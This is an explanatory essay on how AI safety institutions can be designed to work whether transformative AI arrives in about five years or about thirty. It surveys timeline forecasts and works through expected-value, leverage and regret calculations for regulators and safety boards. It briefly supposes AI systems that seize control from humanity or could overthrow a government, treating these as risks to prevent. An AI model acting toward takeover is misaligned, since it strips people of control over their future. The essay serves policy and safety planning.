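# Designing AI safety institutions for both short and long timelines

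## What AI timelines are and why they matter for institutions

AI safety institutions are organisations meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. They include research programmes on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, government regulators and testing bodies, and safety boards inside AI companies. These institutions are hard to design because nobody knows when AI powerful enough to transform the world will arrive. If it arrives in five years, an institution that takes eight years to build will be too late to help, but one built around the AI companies of 2026 may have nothing left to supervise in 2056.

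Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives examples of what would count: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals clashed with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could come years apart, and people will argue about whether each has happened. Ord accepts this vagueness because he wants to know when plans should have produced results, since the upheaval will probably disrupt whatever people are still building when it comes. There are more precise tests, such as the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, but a planner who used one would still have to guess how far that year is from the one in which plans stop working.

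An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. People often call timelines "short" or "long", but the meaning of both words has drifted. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT "short" meant ten to twenty years and "long" meant no sign of human-level AI for at least thirty. Many people with long timelines now expect it in ten or twenty years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for human-level AI fell from about fifty years away to about five over a five-year period. Here, "short" means arrival in about five years and "long" means arrival in about thirty.

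### Reading a forecast

Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, meaning he gives a 10% chance that it arrives by about 2029 and a 10% chance that it still hasn't arrived in the 2120s.

Daniel Kokotajlo has a reputation for much shorter timelines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution. Yet the curve that Ord reproduces from Kokotajlo, for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is also very wide. It peaks in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. Curves like this have a long tail of later dates because the arrival date cannot be earlier than today, but nothing limits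 how late it can be.

Such a curve is hard to sum up in a single year. The peak is the most likely year, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is better, but Ord points out that most people who hear "four years" understand something like three to five, whereas Kokotajlo meant a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than twenty-five. Ord also splits the curve by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for anything later. On those numbers, a ministry that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

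Forecasters who name a specific year can also lose credibility. Kokotajlo and his co-authors set their scenario in the year they thought most likely, although their median estimates were later, and in November 2025 they added a note to correct the resulting misunderstanding. Ord expects that some people will dismiss the whole outlook if 2027 passes quietly. News coverage makes this worse. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of Nextgov, a news site for US government technology staff, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That describes the early edge of a distribution, but readers can easily remember it as a predicted date. If an agency's founders justify it by such a date and the date passes without superintelligence, the agency will have to explain why.

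### One word, several events

Forecasts also differ because they are about different things. Much of the literature uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do roughly what people can do. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a 2023 survey of academic AI researchers gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on how AGI was defined.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for roughly "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares two newer forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich's yearly *State of AI Report* predicted in October 2026 that AGI would come in 2027, without defining it. A panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute had earlier given a median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human.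 Only the panel's forecast specifies an event, so nobody can say how far apart the two are.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, uses narrower milestones. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so useful that the company would sooner lay off all its human researchers than stop using AI for research. Top-expert-dominating AI, the event on the Kokotajlo curve above, outperforms leading human experts at virtually everything intellectual. One of the main disagreements is whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to top-expert-dominating AI. Kokotajlo thinks automated research would probably speed up progress a great deal. Sceptics reply that progress would then have to wait for things from outside the laboratory, such as data on kinds of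 work unrelated to AI (Tadepalli, 2026, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*).

Other dates matter too, and some have little to do with how an AI system performs in tests. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the first impact on the physical world and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Which date an institution should plan around depends on its job. One that helps displaced workers needs to be ready when jobs disappear, while one meant to stop people losing control of AI must finish its work before the point of no return, which could come while daily life still looks normal.

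Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Its dates are therefore earlier than it would expect under effective regulation. An institution with the power to slow AI development partly determines the timeline it is preparing for.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

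AI systems now do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. On November 5, 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a close look inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

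Outsiders cannot fully check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment still changed forecasts, and Ord's account of Kokotajlo's views was out of date within the year. Assuming no substantial slowdown, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability of less than 4% that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

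Others who have looked at the same evidence are further apart:

- Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed him in November.
- Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving AI until it surpasses every human expert) before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought the two together, and gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Ord had earlier quoted him at 2045 for the automation of remote work.
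- Tadepalli thinks that people have moved too far. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their own work up to twelve times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean that the company would sooner lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which he finds incredible. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI, and their answers imply a gain of about 1.3 times.

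Tadepalli's objection is a good argument against treating 2027 as the expected date, but a much weaker argument for waiting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics did worst, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are some reason to give less weight to the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, though eighteen months of results are thin evidence about a date decades away. Kokotajlo's group has also erred in the other direction. In August it judged that progress was roughly 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

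An institution's designers should worry at least as much about how often forecasts change as about any particular date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from 2027, where it had stood since 2022, to 2028 in February 2025. By the time Ord wrote, it was 2030. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November he expected superintelligence in 2027. These forecasts cover somewhat different events, but the dates moved later and then earlier again in less than two years, before a regulator started in early 2025 would have finished hiring.

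### Five years or thirty

If transformative AI arrives five years from now, in 2031, the world will be largely familiar. Only one US presidential election will have taken place. The leading AI companies will probably be ones that exist today, using methods developed from today's, so someone designing an institution now can name the companies it should supervise and write tests for the kind of system those companies build.

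Thirty years from 2026 is 2056, eight US presidential elections away. Ord writes that as early as 2035, other companies could be in the lead after a financial bust, AI could rely on new core techniques, and there could be mass unemployment and strong public feelings about AI. He notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. The companies, governments and techniques of 2026 are unlikely to survive in recognisable form for thirty years.

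A measure can help if transformative AI comes at one time and do harm if it comes at another. Ord's example is the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If transformative AI comes soon, the restrictions deny a rival the hardware when it matters. If it comes in 2035, they may have given China thirteen years of incentive to build a better chip industry of its own. Ord writes that White House officials considered this while drafting the rules but were focused on shorter timelines.

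Two measures make the comparison more exact. Lead time is the number of years an institution or project takes, once started, to have its intended effect. Readiness is the share of that effect the institution could deliver if transformative AI arrived in a given year. Readiness changes from year to year and can fall as well as rise.

AI governance, the study of how societies should steer and regulate AI, is a research programme that illustrates both lead time and readiness. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field and Ord did not know what the term meant. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. The field's lead time was therefore up to ten years. If transformative AI had arrived in 2018, the field's readiness would have been close to zero.

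A regulator that a parliament creates in 2027 might spend a year finding a director and a budget, two more hiring people who can test AI systems, and another getting its first binding rules through consultation and the courts. Its lead time would then be four years. Its readiness might be 10% in 2028 and 90% in 2031, then decline if the statute describes AI in terms that engineers no longer use.

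A company safety board can be much quicker to set up. Suppose an AI company appoints five outsiders in January, with the right to see test results and block a release, and they review their first model in June. The lead time is about six months, and readiness is high by the end of the year. Readiness in 2056 is zero if the company has gone bankrupt or later managers have removed the board's veto.

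The design question is whether one institution can be ready at both dates, and how much readiness it would give up at each compared with a body designed for that date alone. In an invented example, a regulator with detailed rules for current AI models would reach 90% readiness in 2031 and 10% in 2056, while one with broad powers, well-trained staff and few rules would reach 40% and 80%. A mixed design that reached 70% at both dates would give up 20 points in 2031 and 10 in 2056. A real compromise could do much worse. If it reached only 30% at each date, it would be better to have two separate bodies, or one designed for a single date.

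## How an uncertain arrival date changes what a project is worth

Readiness alone cannot settle a choice between two designs when one does better in 2031 and the other in 2056. A planner also has to judge how likely each date is, and how much good the work could do there. The second of these is leverage: how much a unit of effort improves the outcome, given a particular arrival date. A project's expected value combines all three:

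expected value = Σₜ p(t) × r(t) × L(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives at date t, r(t) is the project's readiness at that date, and L(t) is the leverage of effort at that date. To get the project's expected value, the planner multiplies the three for each date and adds up the results. Take a regulator that would be 90% ready in 2031 and 10% ready in 2056, with an even chance of each date and equal leverage of 1. Its expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If effort did three times as much good in 2031, the expected value would be 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.4. The units are arbitrary, so the numbers are only useful for comparing projects. Some planners would rather minimise regret or do acceptably well in every scenario than maximise expected value.

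### What a slow project loses

In his Forethought essay, Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He allows about five years for a book to have real impact, because the author has to plan it, win a contract, write it and wait for the publisher, and readers then take another year or more to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the book is worthless when transformative AI comes first and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1, or 80% of its value without a deadline.

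Ord now thinks he used to give this consideration far too much weight. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because AGI might be too close, and after it came out he assumed there was no time for another. The same arithmetic applies to founding an organisation or a research field, doing foundational research, or rising through the ranks of a government. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he reckons that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. A 20% loss is small compared with a multiplier that large. Few new organisations grow so much, though, and Ord's general claim is more modest. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they allow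 for AI timelines.

The 80% is a little generous, because a book that starts to have an effect in year five has only a year of influence if AI arrives in year six. The bigger problem is the one-in-five chance of early arrival, which is Ord's estimate from before the autumn of 2026. If Lifland and colleagues are right that the chance of arrival before 2028 is 35–65%, a five-year project keeps at most 35–65% of its value, since AI could also arrive between 2028 and the project's completion.

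Ord thinks that governments, universities and civil society do too little to hedge against early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may be betting on it rather than just hedging. He recommends a portfolio of projects suited to different arrival dates and judged as a whole, not that everyone start slow projects. Someone should be preparing for each plausible date, but no individual has to prepare for all of them. For example, a town under a volcano that might erupt next year or in ten years needs both an evacuation plan and earthworks to divert the lava.

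Specialising makes sense because people differ in what they can have ready by a given date. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. Institutions differ in the same way. Company safety boards and new regulators, for example, have different lead times.

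### When early effort counts for more

The book calculation assumes that a unit of effort is equally useful whenever AI arrives, which Ord himself doubts. He expects direct work to be worth more today than later because few people work on AI safety and governance now, and he thinks that in some cases this difference matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Suppose that effort counts k times as much if AI arrives within five years, and that the chance of this is q. An immediate project with a payoff of 1 helps in both early and late worlds, so its expected value is qk + (1 − q). A five-year project with a payoff of M helps only in late worlds, so its expected value is M(1 − q). The two are equal when

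M = 1 + qk/(1 − q)

With Ord's q of 0.2, a five-year project must promise 1.25 times the payoff of an immediate one if k is 1, 1.75 times if k is 3, and 3.5 times if k is 10. Higher probabilities of early arrival raise the bar quickly:

| Chance of arrival within five years | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 35% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 65% | 2.9 | 6.6 | 19.6 |

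Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. An advantage of that size would be enough in most of the top row, but not in most of the bottom row. Todd found that almost all forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, which gives planners a reason to try the lower rows too.

The formula also favors the immediate project by assuming that it keeps its full value in late worlds. If it keeps only a share d, the 1 in the formula becomes d. A company safety board that managers have dissolved by the time AI arrives has a d of zero. With q at 0.2 and k at 3, a five-year project then needs only 0.75 times the board's payoff to match it. At that value of q, whether a quick institution lasts matters more than whether k is 1 or 3.

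### Arguments about leverage

Many people in AI safety believe that k is well above 1. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that they should be less confident.

The usual argument for working on short timelines is that they are neglected. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of the people who have worked on its dangers will be those already doing so, and each will have had a larger share of the impact. With twenty more years, governments and philanthropists would probably join in, and projects already under way would have time to produce results. This is a good reason for a finance ministry that has never considered early arrival to start. The argument is weaker for an established AI safety group, because Ord sees many more pleas in that community for work on short timelines than on long ones.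 An extra person there may find more neglected work on long timelines.

People can also predict the near future better. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Simeon Campos (writing as simeon_c, 2022) compared AGI arriving before and after 2030. If it came before 2030, he was 85% confident that an organisation already trying to build it would succeed, and 60% confident that a few suppliers would still dominate the supply of computing power. If it came later, he was 80% confident that some governments would be in the race to build it, and 90% confident that more companies would be. He therefore favoured work on how AI companies govern themselves if AGI came early, and work with national governments and Chinese researchers if it came late. His percentages express confidence that a strategy is better in one period than the other, but not how much better, so they cannot be used to estimate k.

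Campos was also 70% confident that national policy would have no strong positive effect before 2030. Delaney disagrees, at least about the United States, where he thinks government policy matters on nearly all timelines. They disagree mainly about how long policy takes to have an effect. Campos thought advocates would first have to change public opinion, which would probably take more than seven years. A government that already has officials working on AI can fund, regulate or direct companies sooner than that.

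The near term is easier to predict, which is a good reason to plan for it in detail, but not to neglect things that would be useful in many futures. *Timelines to what?*, an essay about AI timelines and career choice, contrasts a master's degree in public policy with research aimed at long timelines. The degree is useful in many worlds where AI does not come soon, but to do the research, people have to guess how AI will be built by then, and they could be wrong.

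Another argument is that long-term work can wait. If the next few years pass without transformative AI, people can still turn to slower plans, but they can't go back and prepare for an arrival that has already happened. Delaney counts this as option value, the value of being able to choose later with more knowledge. He adds that the argument fails for work that people must do in sequence. If an international agreement needs fifteen years of negotiation and must be in force by 2045, the talks must begin by 2030. Some research and political careers also have to proceed in sequence. MacAskill and Taylor give the example of supporting candidates for state office, who may need years to reach a more influential position.

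The best-known argument for focusing on long timelines is that resources compound. Money earns returns, researchers train other researchers, and organisations recruit. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, resources would multiply by 2 to 6 over eight years and by 6 to 56 over eighteen. But such growth can reverse suddenly. The forum edition of their note, *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher Leverage*, explains that the figure for money leaves out $16.5 billion from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022.

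Even steady growth in resources might not raise leverage, because governments and other funders would also have more money and would take many of the best opportunities. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, which gives them unusual access. MacAskill and Taylor expect the researchers' influence to shrink if governments take over AI projects or China takes the lead.

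Extra years would also bring better understanding. MacAskill and Taylor point out that researchers have analysed some dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years. Another decade or two might reveal much better ways to prevent them. But if everyone understands the dangers better, the world is also more likely to deal with them unaided, so any particular institution would add less.

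Two more of the arguments on Delaney's list follow from the same model, though they seem to conflict. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the danger to lie in unusually early arrivals and work on those, while someone who thinks it is very likely should expect survival mainly in worlds with more time and work on those. Both put effort where the outcome is in doubt. On a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that Delaney mentions, a small unit of effort raises the chance of success, P, in proportion to P × (1 − P). That product is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.09 when P is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when P is 99%. A planner who expects a 50% chance of success with early arrival and 90% with late arrival therefore gets a k of about 2.8. One who expects 10% and 50% gets about 0.36, which means late worlds have more leverage.

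Delaney gives further reasons to act on longer timelines. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later, and anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unreceptive to AI regulation may prefer to plan for its successors. He still finds the case for shorter timelines a bit stronger, and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. On Ord's distribution, that date falls between 2031 and 2038, so favoring shorter timelines in this way still means planning for a date after 2027.

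### How good is the future that the work would save?

Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. MacAskill and Taylor account for this, unlike the arguments about neglectedness and growth. They calculate the value of preventing takeover as the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup, they multiply the improvement by the chance of avoiding takeover.

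In an invented example, a future after takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. If there is an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, and a future without takeover would be worth 0.25, then cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the expected value, whereas raising the value of a future without takeover by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.

To compare arrival dates, the two authors separately estimated how good the future would be if AI systems fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that most of the value lies in reaching something close to the best possible future, and broke the chance of that into four steps. Each probability assumes no takeover and success in the rows above it:

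| | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect well or to combine different values | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
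| Value of the future, as reported | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

The top row covers cases in which fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's estimates for 2027 and 2045 show why 2035 comes out best. If AI research is automated in 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, with a 22% risk that a coup follows, which adds about 19 points of risk. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration, which adds 5 more. If automation comes in 2045 instead, she puts the American contribution at only about 2 points, because the country is better prepared, but the Chinese contribution at 25.

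In the row below, MacAskill and Taylor both expect the risk of war and engineered pandemics to accumulate over the years, but this makes little difference to the result. They disagree most about values. MacAskill puts some weight on a very demanding standard that only people who start out broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet, so his numbers are far lower than Taylor's. They still agree that 2035 is the best of the three dates. The last row covers societies that fix their values too early, suppress true ideas or fail to strike bargains between different moral views. Taylor expects open, democratic societies to be more likely in 2035 and worries more about AI-driven shifts in values by 2045.

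Taylor's reported totals make a future that begins in 2035 worth 1.29 times as much as one that begins in 2027, and 1.93 times as much as one that begins in 2045. MacAskill's totals give ratios of 1.54 and 1.58. A team that could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do more good in the 2027 scenario only if it could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's numbers, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. Taylor's 1.93 appears to contain an error, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would make the ratio about 1.75.

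MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well achieve the extra reduction, and should concentrate on short timelines. They advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027 when skilled people are scarcer than money. A slower transition might also give funders time to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers under human control. For work on improving the future in other ways, they tentatively favour longer timelines such as 2045, because they expect takeover to be less likely then. A new public institution's position is more like a funder's, since it needs years to turn a budget into trained staff.

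Neither author trusts the numbers much. They had expected long timelines to come out best, but changed their minds when they considered how much more likely China was to gain a decisive lead. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines first, and they consider the method more important than the result. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows guesses, and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the reflection row. A government that mainly wants to keep its citizens alive might reasonably ignore these rows, and its leverage would then depend almost entirely on how much risk it could remove at each date.

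### Putting 44% of the weight before 2029

*Timelines to what?* reaches a result much more favourable to short timelines. It replaces the arrival date with a distribution of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future. People have probably already made some of these decisions, and they will make others after very capable AI arrives, when they choose how to use it. A project that finishes after that arrival may therefore still have some value, whereas Ord's calculation gives it none.

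The essay starts from the views of Ryan Greenblatt, who expects AI to come fairly soon. They imply something like a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. His distribution of important decisions is later, with 40% of their importance after 2036. The essay then multiplies each period by a guess at leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

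| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The essay's test case is a master's degree in public policy, which takes up 2027 and 2028 and then makes its holder 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If transformative AI were certain to come at the end of 2033, the two options would be equal, because seven years of work without the degree are worth the same as five years that each count 1.4 times. With Greenblatt's distribution of decisions, getting the degree is better, by 1.4 × 45 = 63 to 60 for the years up to 2036. With the leverage weights, it is clearly worse, by about 61 to 87, and the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to break even.

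A regulator that opens in 2027 but can do nothing useful until 2031 is in much the same position as the student. It would miss the years before 2029 and half of the next period, so it would keep about 72% of its potential value under the unweighted distribution and about 44% under the weighted one.

The leverage numbers are the weakest part of this calculation. They come from a 2024 internal survey on a slightly different question, and according to the essay they could be totally wrong. Without them, the years before 2029 would have a weight of 15% instead of 44%. With multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3 instead of 3 and 1/3, those years would have a weight of 24%. Most of the 44% therefore comes from the assumption about leverage rather than from a belief that AI will arrive soon.

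The multipliers also don't account for how good the future would be at each date. Dividing the 3 by MacAskill and Taylor's ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 lowers it to between 1.9 and 2.3. With a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, a slow project would then need about 1.5 to 1.6 times the payoff of an immediate one, instead of 1.75. Early work would still count for more, but many slow projects could have a payoff that large.

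### The effect on a choice between regulators

The invented regulators from the comparison of 2031 and 2056 make the stakes for institutional design concrete. If those are the only two possible dates, their expected values are as follows, with each design's readiness in 2031 and 2056 in brackets:

| Chance of 2031, and leverage in 2031 relative to 2056 | Detailed rules (90%, 10%) | Broad powers (40%, 80%) | Mixed design (70%, 70%) |
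|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, k = 1 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 20%, k = 3 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 50%, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 50%, k = 3 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 50%, k = 10 | 4.55 | 2.40 | 3.85 |

At a 20% chance of early arrival, the mixed design is best for any k between about 1.3 and 12. At 50%, it is best for any k between about 0.3 and 3. A legislature could therefore choose the mixed design without settling the dispute over leverage, provided k is not extreme and the design actually achieves 70% readiness. If it achieved only 30% readiness at both dates, it would score 0.42 with a 20% chance of early arrival and a k of 3, well below either specialised regulator.

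## Robustness, hedging and flexibility compared

Robustness, hedging and flexibility are different ways for an institution to cope with both early and late arrival of advanced AI, though people often use the words interchangeably. A government can pay for one and fail to get the others.

A plan is robust if it does acceptably well in every plausible scenario, even if it may not be the best plan in any of them. A hedge is a commitment meant mainly to limit the loss in one particular scenario. A plan is flexible if people can easily change it once they know more, and option value is the value of being able to make that choice later.

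Suppose a government has money for one of three bodies. An emergency team would hire experienced people at once to test current AI models and advise ministers in a crisis. A slow foundation would spend years training researchers and paying for basic work on safety. A small core would start with a few dozen people who could handle an emergency, and would have the legal authority to grow if AI took longer to arrive. The payoffs below are invented, in arbitrary units of harm prevented:

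| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | 60 | 20 |
| Slow foundation | 5 | 90 |
| Small core able to expand | 45 | 65 |

The core is the robust choice because its worst result is 45, compared with 20 for the team and 5 for the foundation. This robustness comes from its flexibility. If a core that never grew would score only 30 on late arrival, the ability to expand adds 35 points when AI comes late and nothing when it comes early. Some robust measures need no flexibility. For example, a rule that AI companies must protect their models from theft could be useful without changes whether AI comes early or late.

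Hedging starts from a plan that someone already prefers. A government that favours the foundation might move a fifth of the budget to an emergency team. If results scale with money, the early payoff rises from 5 to 16 and the late payoff falls from 90 to 76. The government would lose less in the early scenario, but 16 is still a bad result, so the plan is still not robust.

### Expected value against regret

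If p is the chance of early arrival, the expected values are 20 + 40p for the team, 90 − 85p for the foundation and 65 − 20p for the core. The core has the highest expected value when p is between 25/65, or about 0.38, and 0.75. The foundation has the highest below that range, and the team has the highest above it.

A planner who doesn't want to estimate p can use the minimax regret rule. A plan's regret in a scenario is the gap between its payoff and the payoff of the best plan for that scenario. The planner finds each plan's largest regret across the scenarios, then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

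| | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret | Expected value at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | 0 | 70 | 70 | 28 |
| Slow foundation | 55 | 0 | 55 | 73 |
| Small core | 15 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

At p = 0.2, which was Ord's estimate for the next five years, the two rules select different options. Minimax regret selects the core, but choosing it lowers expected value by 12 points.

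In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord says that choosing the plan that minimises regret, rather than the one that maximises impact, is a common mistake in thinking about timelines. Someone who spends years on a project and then sees AI make it obsolete will feel like a "chump", but the decision may still have been right, because a large enough payoff can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

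Minimax regret is a formal rule, while Ord is mostly talking about a feeling, but the rule has a similar fault because it ignores probability. A planner following it would choose the core even if the chance of early arrival were 1%, even though the foundation's expected value would then be 89 and the core's 65.

Adding a plan that the planner rejects can also change which of the other plans the rule favours. Suppose an adviser suggests a crash programme that would score 120 on early arrival and 0 on late arrival. Its largest regret is 90, so the planner rejects it. But the best possible early result is now 120, which raises the core's largest regret from 25 to 75. The team's largest regret is still 70, so the planner has to switch from the core to the team.

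The usual defence of the rule is that nobody knows p. Ord's 20% is well below the 35–65% that Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors now give for arrival before 2028. The foundation beats the core by 12 points if p is 0.2 but trails it by 17 if p is 0.65. A government that expects p to fall within that range therefore risks slightly less by choosing the core.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because a planner who doesn't know p can still use expected value by averaging over the possibilities. The expected values above are linear in p, so someone who gives equal weight to forecasts of 20% and 50% can act as if p were 35%. The foundation then has the higher expected value, at 60 against 58.

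The defence works better when several people have to decide together. Ministers and legislators with different forecasts may never agree on how to weight them, but they might all accept the core. The core is also better suited to changing forecasts. A government relying on Ord's estimate in spring 2026 would have chosen the foundation, and by November one relying on the middle of Lifland and Kokotajlo's range would have chosen the core. A government can't close one body and open another every time forecasters change their minds.

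Ord's advice is also easier for an individual to follow. A researcher who bets on late arrival can rely on others to prepare for early arrival, but a national government may have nobody else to rely on. It could reasonably give up the 12 points to reduce its largest possible regret from 55 to 25. It should still check that this trade is worthwhile at a plausible value of p, so it can't ignore probability altogether.

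### One flexible body or two specialised ones

A government could also split the budget equally between the team and the foundation. If half the money buys half the effect, the payoffs are 32.5 for early arrival and 55 for late arrival. The core does better at both dates, so it is the better choice for any value of p. Even the split that minimizes the largest regret, which gives 44% of the money to the team, has a largest regret of about 31, compared with 25 for the core.

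This result could reverse in real institutions. The first few researchers in a new field often do the most valuable work, so half a budget may buy much more than half the effect. If it bought 70%, the split would score 45.5 and 77 and beat the core at both dates. But two bodies need two directors, two legal teams and two sets of offices. If these costs left each with only 40% of its full effect, the split would score 26 and 44.

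The core's late payoff also depends on a future government paying for it to grow. Without that money, the core would score 30 instead of 65 on late arrival. If early and late arrival were equally likely, its expected value would then be 37.5, compared with 43.75 for the equal split. Having two separate bodies also means that one may survive if a scandal or a hostile minister destroys the other.

Urgent work may push out long-term work when the same people do both. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes how organisations set up foresight offices with much fanfare, only for them to wither or disappear in a reorganisation. The ones that survive have made other departments want what they produce. Popper draws on experience in national security agencies and doesn't count how many offices failed, but the same problem probably arises in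 research offices that also answer ministers' questions. A core team that spends its first five years on emergencies may have nobody left who knows how to build a research programme.

### Robust Decision Making

The comparison so far uses six invented payoffs. In a real decision, planners would be unsure about the payoffs as well as the probabilities. Robust Decision Making is a method for such cases. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have applied it to water supply, energy, flooding and defence.

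Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call uncertainty deep when the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or which model best links actions to consequences. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and find the best plan for it. Under deep uncertainty, this tends to produce either gridlock, because people argue about the forecast, or an overconfident plan that fails when the forecast is wrong.

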